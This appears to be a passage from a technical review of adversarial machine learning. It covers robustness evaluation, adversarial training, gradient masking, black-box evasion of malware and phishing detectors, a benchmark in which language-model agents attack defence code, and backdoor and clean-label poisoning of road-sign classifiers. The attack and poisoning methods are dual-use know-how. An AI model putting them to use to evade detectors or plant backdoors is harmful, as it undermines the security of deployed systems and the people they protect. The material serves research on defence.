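Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is still an upper bound, because a stronger attack may succeed on images that survived. Computing it is also slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports running times of about 115 and 177 hours for the two leading CIFAR-10 models.

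Robustness estimates are less settled for other kinds of budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) limits how many pixels the attacker may change, but not how much each may change. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, its new attack broke 455 images that the established ensemble for that budget missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that the new attack missed, so either attack alone would have overstated the models' robustness. Another kind of budget limits the sum of all the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread across many. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) also capped the change to each value in such attacks. In 18 tests on ordinary networks, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, so these attacks rarely needed large local changes.

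### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training run. Madry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_w(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

The symbol $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ means the largest change to any single value. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters to make the network give the altered images their correct labels. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

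Training against FGSM would take much less computation, but it can produce a network that resists FGSM and almost no other attack. The network's loss becomes so uneven near the training images that a single long step fails to change the label, while several short steps still succeed. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Multi-step training has a milder problem, robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes runs in which robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell significantly, so it matters when training stops.

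The protection from adversarial training also weakens as the perturbation budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a fairly small CIFAR-10 network with PGD training had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 47% at a budget of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255.

Larger networks and more data have raised these figures considerably. Much of the extra data comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) experiments with up to 50 million such images and finds that the diffusion model's internal features also help when the classifier learns directly from them. But scale alone may not be enough. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier research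 on CIFAR-10 found that robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer show their original class clearly and fool people too.

### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training offers no proof that a better attack will fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that does. It takes any classifier $f$, adds random noise to many copies of the image, and returns the most common label:

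$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. Then no change with a length below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and length means the square root of the sum of squared changes.

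The proof compares the cloud of noisy copies around the original image with the cloud around the altered image. If the images are close, the clouds overlap heavily, and the winning share can't differ much between them. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a plane at right angles to the change. There, a change of length $r$ lowers the share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. For any other classifier with the same $p$, the share falls by no more than this, so the guarantee holds for any network.

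With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and a share of 99%, the radius is about 0.58. The usual budget allows a change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing them all by that much gives a change of length 1.74, which the certificate doesn't cover. If every value may change, it guarantees safety only up to about 2.7/255 per value. More noise would widen the radius for a given share of votes, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs. The defender also has to estimate $p$ by sampling, which takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong.

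On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model before classifying them.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Most published defences had no such guarantee, and many failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. A frequent cause was gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves misclassified inputs as close to the original image as before. For example, a defence might round every colour value to a coarse scale. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. The attacker can overcome this by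 applying the rounding when computing the network's output, but treating it as having no effect when computing the gradient. Against a defence that transforms its input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used methods like these in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to examine nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They also listed symptoms of masking that a defender can look for. An attack with several steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. If either condition fails, the test is faulty. By 2020 many defenders were running adaptive attacks of their own, but they had little incentive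 to keep looking for one that would defeat their defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

Purification defences use a diffusion model to remove the perturbation before classification. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes one such defence, cites several studies showing that AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of these defences. PGD with averaged gradients gives a lower, more credible estimate. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the slow progress on small perturbations to lax evaluation. They consider small perturbations a toy problem compared with securing language models.

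Breaking a defence takes a person a lot of work, and researchers have begun to measure how much of it a language model can do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, with the original research code, and adds 24 versions rewritten for a self-study course. An agent was given the code and 1,000 images and had to alter the images within the usual limit on the size of the changes. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

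In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the originals, breaking 11 of 51. Most of its failures came before the attack itself. It got 31 of the defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. It never found the fix when a gradient pointed in a useless direction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked.

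In the version published that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the originals, and the best combination of agents broke 37%. These are the benchmark's latest scores, but they are almost certainly out of date because models have improved greatly at long programming tasks since mid-2025. The online log of the attacks stops even earlier, at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As one sign of the improvement, *Claudini* reports that agents have devised algorithms for attacking language models that outperform the existing ones. If agents become reliable at this work, defenders could run a serious adaptive attack before publishing and would have much less excuse for weak tests.

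### What robustness costs

RobustBench, an online leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because a standard attack cannot test them fairly. In October 2020 its leading CIFAR-10 model had 91.10% accuracy on clean images and 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255.

The top model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) dates from 2024 and has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy had risen by about nine points in four years, but an attacker could still change the label for roughly a fifth of the images the model normally gets right.

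Bunzel is mainly interested in how much accuracy defended models lose on ordinary images. Papers on defences rarely report how well an undefended network would do, so he compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with undefended ones.

| Test set and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against a similar undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
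| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. The 17.5-point loss there is uncertain because, for most of those models, Bunzel had no figure for an undefended network of the same design and used a related design instead. For the ten with an exact match, the mean loss was 14 points. The averages also include models from as early as 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, 5.85 points below the best undefended model of any design, which reaches 99.5%. The robust models therefore misclassify about six in every hundred ordinary photographs, compared with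 one in two hundred for the undefended model, a large increase for an application that nobody is likely to attack.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% robust and 91.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a higher robust figure than the 2024 leader's 75.28%. Wang replaces the last layer of an existing robust network, which had scored 74.1% in his tests. The new layer computes a typical set of features for each class and chooses the class whose features are closest to the image's. It derives those typical features partly from the other images in the same test batch, so an image's label can depend on the images that accompany it. Wang acknowledges that the design also masks gradients, so he attacked smoother stand-ins for the model and ran Square Attack on the model itself. Those are sensible precautions, but they are not the leaderboard's test, and given the history of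 such defences, 75.28% remains the better benchmark at least until someone else has attacked Wang's model.

### Rival explanations

The argument from linearity explains why one long step along the gradient is enough to fool ordinary networks, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that more inputs also increase the score differences between real images of different classes. An aligned change of 0.96 is dangerous only if the normal gap between classes is of similar size, and the number of inputs doesn't determine whether it is. Catastrophic overfitting is further evidence against the account, because networks trained on FGSM examples can become far from linear around their training images and remain easy to fool.

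In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, and training a network only for accuracy does nothing to discourage their use. To test this, the researchers slightly altered each training image so that an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats or ships. Yet a new network trained on these images labelled 63% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of normal images.

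This explanation also accounts for the drop in accuracy, since adversarial training forces a network to give up patterns that help on clean images. It doesn't cover every case, though. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one particular network.

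Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They consider all possible inputs to which a network gives a certain label with a probability above 90%, and call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 90%. To count the directions in which the samples vary, they used the participation ratio,

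$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one of the samples' principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and equals the number of inputs if it is the same in every direction.

The set of real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had about 10 dimensions, while the set of images that an ordinary network assigns to one class had about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to nearly every point. In a simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, the expected squared distance from a random image contains the term $(D-d)/6$, so each missing dimension adds one sixth. The squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. By this account, adversarial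 examples exist because the "cat" region passes close to nearly every picture of a dog.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions, and the researchers found this pattern across 18 networks. The most robust had a ratio of about 250, still far above that of real photographs. Samples from ordinary networks looked like noise, but a few from the most robust ones looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

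The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method itself may link the two quantities. The search begins with noise that varies in all 3,072 directions and stops as soon as the probability passes 90%. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops almost at once, and the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise. A high dimension count may therefore result from the network's fragility rather than cause it. The fixed threshold also makes networks harder to compare. Robust networks typically give real images probabilities of only 60–70%, so a 90% threshold selects unusually extreme inputs for them but quite normal ones for ordinary networks. None of the 18 networks was trained directly for fewer dimensions. Training one that way and then checking whether it resists attack would be a better test.

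If robustness came from seeing categories as people do, the most robust networks should also agree with people on unfamiliar images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that four robust ImageNet classifiers did not, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time.

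The average had to be near 50% because the two classifiers gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each choice, but a single classifier with human-like categories could have scored about 86%. None of the four did much better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among those 17 models, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement with participants.

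The two studies can both be right. Salvatore and colleagues argue that full robustness requires human-like categories, while Reznik and colleagues show that the robustness achieved so far hasn't produced them. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated pictures were farther away than that. But the result from Reznik and colleagues is evidence against taking the recognisable horses and dogs as a sign that robust networks are steadily approaching human vision. Of the three explanations, the one based on fragile features has the strongest support, because Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data and observed the effect, whereas the evidence for the geometric account is a correlation.

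### Printed pictures and stickers

All the attacks so far assume that the attacker can edit the network's input directly. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them. But in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed altered stop signs from various distances and angles, and found that a detector recognised most of them. Fine patterns blur with distance, and a change computed for one view does not line up with the pixels in another.

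Attackers can allow for this by optimising over many simulated views at once. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every test photograph taken from a fixed position and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. The stickers were plainly visible, and the photographs from fixed positions included sharp angles only at close range. The classifier was a small research network that received pictures already cropped to the sign. A driving system has to find the sign first and can combine many frames, maps and other sensors, so the 84.8% does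 not measure how often a car using such a system would fail to stop.

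## Malware and phishing detectors: attacks without access to the model

A malware detector checks whether a program is malicious, and a phishing detector checks whether a web page imitates a bank, shop or other well-known site to steal passwords. Security companies usually keep the parameters of these models secret, so an attacker has to rely on the detector's output or on guesses about its design. The attacker also has less freedom than with photographs, because a small edit can stop a program from running, whereas almost any change to a photograph's pixels leaves a valid picture.

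### Three ways to attack a hidden model

Some detectors return a score, such as an estimated probability that a file is malicious. An attacker who sees the score can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute, by raising and lowering one input value slightly and comparing the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ picks out the $i$-th value. Each value takes two queries, so one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, takes 6,144 queries. A 20-step attack takes about 123,000. Attackers can avoid most of these queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction and averaging the results over several directions. With 50 directions per step, 20 steps take 2,000 queries, but the estimated gradient is rougher. Square Attack, part of AutoAttack,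 also uses only the scores.

Yes-or-no answers give less information, so a label-only attack begins as Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters did, by finding a borderline case. For images, it takes one picture that already gets the wanted label and one that doesn't, and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. Ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. At the boundary between the two labels, small random changes $u_1, \dots, u_B$ often alter the verdict, and the attacker can average them:

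$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b u_b$$

$v_b$ is +1 if the changed picture gets the wanted label and −1 if it does not, so $\hat{g}$ points roughly into the region with the wanted label. The attack steps in that direction, moves back towards the original picture until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats. The earliest label-only attacks on large photographs could take hundreds of thousands of queries per picture. Later versions reduced this to thousands.

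An attacker who develops the attack on a surrogate model needs very few queries to the target, and in the best case only the attack itself. Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task tend to rely on some of the same fragile patterns, but the attacker has to guess what data the target was trained on. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) reports about 13,000 tests in which attacker and victim could differ in the source of their data, the design of their models and the balance between classes. These mismatches made the attacks noticeably less successful. Many earlier experiments had trained the surrogate on the same data set as the target, which makes the method look more effective than it would be without that shared data.

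Published query counts can also make attacks look easier than they are. Papers on black-box attacks have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but Wu (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, found that the attacks did worse against commercial image services than against the local models researchers usually test them on. One difference is that a real service may resize, crop or compress a picture before the model receives it. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes queries on changes that the processing removes. Sitawarin (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter!*, shows how to work out the hidden processing with a few hundred queries, after which the attacks were as effective as against the model alone.

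### Objects that must still work

The label-only search relies on midpoints, and there is no midpoint between two programs. Gradients are also harder to use. A detector for Android apps might turn each app into a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app requests a certain permission, contacts a certain address or contains a certain component. Computing the list from the app is easy, but an attack on the list may produce one that no working app has. Attacks on phishing detectors have the same problem, since a page with nowhere to type a password might well look harmless to a detector but couldn't collect passwords.

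Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attack on real objects has to satisfy. The attacker needs a set of changes that software can make automatically. The altered object must keep the behaviour that matters, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any processing that comes before the model, such as a tool that strips out unused code. Meeting these conditions usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. If $\varphi$ is the function that turns an object $z$ into its feature list $x$, and $T$ is the alteration, then

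$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ is the collection of side effects.

Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of 2.0 and blocks anything above zero. The attacker finds a feature with a weight of −2.5, so adding it should lower the score to −0.5. But a working app can't have that feature without also requesting a permission weighted +0.4 and including a component weighted +0.3. The score is therefore 0.2, and the detector still blocks the app. Side effects like these can also help the attacker, and in general nobody can compute them without building the altered object.

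Pierazzi and colleagues proved that if no permitted change to the features fools the classifier, then no real object will fool it either, provided the permitted changes include every change that a real object could produce. They also proved that a successful change to the features guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, without side effects. That condition holds for digital photographs, where an attacker can set each pixel independently, but not for most software. An experiment that alters only feature lists therefore reveals a possible weakness, and someone still has to show that a working program can exploit it.

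The researchers then attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector built on a linear support vector machine, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to alter more features. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. Their software added code from harmless apps to malicious ones without changing the malicious behaviour. Every altered app that the software managed to build got past its target detector, and most took less than 100 seconds to make.

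The hardened detector forced the attack to change more features, but by most measures, such as size, the resulting apps differed little from those made to fool the ordinary detector. One piece of borrowed code can alter many features together, so the number of altered features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Experiments on features alone can overestimate robustness by treating easy attacks as difficult, or underestimate it by counting attacks that no program could carry out.

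The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-transplanting software crashed. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but could not test everything each app does. The experiment shows that the need to keep a program working is not much of a defence by itself. But because the attacker had full white-box knowledge, it doesn't measure how well an attacker would do without access to the model.

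### Two commercial systems

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, a commercial malware detector that relied on machine learning. Skylight's researchers had studied a copy of the product and found that the model was strongly biased towards files resembling a particular video game. When they added harmless material from the game to a sample of 384 malicious files, the detector accepted nearly 90% of them. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and updated its product.

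This attack used the same method as the good-word attack on spam filters, and it required no gradients. Skilled people had to reverse-engineer the product, but once they had found the bias, the same addition worked on many unrelated files. A limit on queries would not have prevented this, because customers install the detector on their own computers, where an attacker can study a copy for as long as necessary.

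Attackers may also have the actual model for one part of a system whose other parts are secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines Gmail, which uses a model called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published Magika but not the scanners, so the researchers could use gradients to attack Magika. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify its type in 90% of cases, which could send the file to the wrong scanner. The researchers also trained a more robust version, which Google put into use. Changing 50 bytes fooled that version only 20% of the time.

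### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out both of those attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that criminals use much simpler tactics, and that security staff therefore give defences against adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning to compare web pages with those of known brands.

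In July 2022 alone, the detector sent human experts about 9,000 pages that it could not classify confidently. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small group of the rest more closely, and the project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The phishers had used tricks that defenders had known about for decades, such as blurring or cropping a brand's logo.

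*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind, which blocks a page if it is highly confident that the page imitates a brand, accepts the page if its confidence is low, and sends the cases in between to an analyst. The company took its sample from these uncertain cases, so a page that evaded the detector completely would score low and be left out. The sample is therefore good evidence that crude tricks often partly work, but weak evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, which it would be most likely to miss.

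After getting past the detector, a phishing page must still fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages from the uncertain group, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including people with computing expertise, while most participants easily recognised others as suspicious. Counting evasions gives all these pages equal weight, but a company would do better to first fix the detector's errors on pages that also fool people.

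Human skill can replace much of the computation in an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of web pages. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last. Ranking attacks by query count alone ignores the time people spend thinking between queries.

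An attack that needs 1,000 immediate responses from one model would be hard to carry out against Facebook's spam detection, another case that Apruzzese and colleagues describe. The system passes activity through several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, so few events reach the deep learning at the end. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change affected the result.

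### What practitioners report

Surveys cover a wider range of organisations, though in less detail. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 people who worked with machine learning, mostly in industry. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of the 24 described an attack on the machine learning itself. The others gave too little detail or described data breaches and ordinary security problems, such as the theft of computing power.

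Three of those five replies concerned evasion and two concerned poisoning. In one evasion case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system. The other two were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. So the survey contains perhaps three deliberate attacks, and nothing in its descriptions suggests that any of them used an optimisation algorithm.

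A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 respondents what outsiders could do to a system. About half had models in production. The conditions for white-box evasion existed for 4.1% of respondents, and those for black-box evasion existed for 34.6%.

| Queries that an outsider could submit | Share of respondents | Black-box evasion papers needing this many |
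|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000, but limited | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |

The remaining respondents, about 19%, didn't answer this question. The counts of papers come from an earlier overview of image attacks and classify each paper by the fewest queries its attacks needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on the range that is rarest in practice. The mismatch is smaller than it seems, though, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or there is none, as was the case for about 24% of respondents. Grosse and colleagues also advise aiming for fewer than 100 queries, which is still sensible because a company can introduce a limit at any time.

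Self-reports can't establish how common attacks are. When an evasion attack succeeds, the detector records the object as harmless, so the victim may never find out. People may also mistake a deliberate attack for an ordinary error, or the reverse, and some can't discuss incidents because of confidentiality. Both surveys recruited largely through personal contacts and online communities, and their respondents were mainly in Europe and North America. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022) and found that they often confused attacks on models with other security problems. One person started a sentence by describing evasion and ended it by talking about cryptographic keys. The interviews also produced evidence of partly automated fraud against machine learning systems, so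 the low numbers in the surveys don't mean that such attacks are absent.

More recent work has not filled the gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detectors that watch network traffic for break-ins, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. It bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues and cites no new count of incidents from 2025 or 2026.

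### Whether laboratory attacks measure real risk

The strongest criticism of the standard threat model concerns network traffic, where an attacker usually can't query the detector and the features depend on one another. Sending more packets, for example, changes the number of bytes and often the duration of a connection. *A No-Defense Defense* concludes that simple blind changes are a more realistic threat, and that most defences against gradient-based attacks give too little protection to justify their drawbacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that continual retraining changes the detector, which makes it harder to attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already questioned how far accuracy on altered test images applies to deployed systems, where attackers have other methods.

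Defenders of worst-case testing reply that attackers adapt. Phishers crop logos because this still works, and if detectors could handle cropped logos, phishers would have a reason to adopt better methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. The failure of the masked-gradient defences it tested is good evidence that untested defences are fragile. But the attackers were researchers, whose motives differ from those of criminals, so the result doesn't show how soon a criminal would bother to break such a defence.

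Whether real attackers compute gradients also matters less than the slogan suggests. An altered file doesn't reveal how its maker found the alteration, and in their slides Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The Gmail study assumes that an attacker without gradients runs much the same search but picks candidate changes at random. Gradients mainly save that attacker effort, so a detector that withstands a thorough gradient-based search should also withstand most searches without gradients, as long as the defence hasn't merely masked the gradient.

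The two sides are largely answering different questions. A worst-case test estimates what a capable attacker could achieve, which is the right standard for a claim that a detector is robust. A company deciding what to fix this year also needs to know how many attackers will try, how much money and work an attack would take, and what the company would lose. Research has supplied little of this information. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's work. Agents like the ones tested in AutoAdvExBench can now do part of the work of designing an attack, so the argument that sophisticated attacks take too much labour is weaker than it was in 2022.

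*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, May 2026) argues that the field's incentives also skew published research towards attacks. An attack paper needs to break only one system, often under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks without making the model slower or less accurate. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and close to even at AI conferences.

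The overall ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are counted. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 and 162. The difference between security and AI conferences is more informative, because it suggests that what gets published depends partly on reviewers' habits. Even so, an imbalance doesn't prove that there are too few defences. Zhang considers the objections that researchers must understand threats before they can counter them, and that many defences already exist but are hard to build into products. Zhang accepts that the first objection may hold for newer areas, but finds it less convincing for adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for years.

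The second objection is harder to answer by counting papers, because companies seldom publish the protections they use. The count also omits papers that contribute about equally to attack and defence. The Gmail study could easily be one of them, although its attack led directly to a defence that Google deployed.

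## Road-sign classifiers: hidden triggers planted during training

Eykholt and colleagues had to compute a pattern of stickers that would make a classifier misread a stop sign, because the classifier had been trained without tampering. An attacker who can tamper with the training can choose the sticker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector with a backdoor. It recognised ordinary stop signs but read most of them as speed limit signs when they carried the trigger, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note.

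### How a network learns the trigger

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted the trigger onto copies of stop signs, labelled the copies as speed limits, and trained a standard network on the originals and the copies together. The network therefore minimised

$$\sum_{i} \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j} \ell(f_w(\tau(x_j)), t)$$

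where $\tau$ pastes the trigger onto an image and $t$ is the wrong label. Apart from the trigger, the copies look just like images with the opposite label, so the network can reduce both sums only by responding to the trigger. That is easy to learn, because the pattern hardly varies and always comes with the same label. It also costs little accuracy elsewhere, since ordinary photographs almost never contain it.

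| Trigger used in training | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The flower network is the hardest of the three backdoored networks to detect from average accuracy, because its average is slightly higher than the honest network's. All three did worse than the honest network on speed limit signs, by 4 to 12 points, but a customer with no honest network for comparison would have had little reason to find that odd. A backdoor doesn't have to cause such a drop. When Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger in a classifier of handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 points.

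They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work through a camera, but not how reliably.

Normal testing misses the backdoor because test images don't contain the trigger, and trying every possible trigger is impractical. On an image of 32 × 32 pixels, a sticker of 4 × 4 black or white pixels can have 65,536 patterns in 841 positions, so a tester would need about 55 million versions of every test image. Looking inside the network is more promising. In the road-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

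### Poisoning without false labels

A person checking the training data would notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can do without false labels. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, say a fish that the victim will classify later, and a base image $x_b$ from another class, say a dog. The poisoned image is

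$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|h(x) - h(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

where $h(x)$ stands for the features that the network computes in its next-to-last layer. The second term keeps the picture looking like the dog, so anyone labelling it will write "dog". The first term gives it almost the same features as the fish, which is why the method is called feature collision. When the victim trains the network to call this image a dog, the boundary between the classes moves to include it, and the fish ends up on the dog side too.

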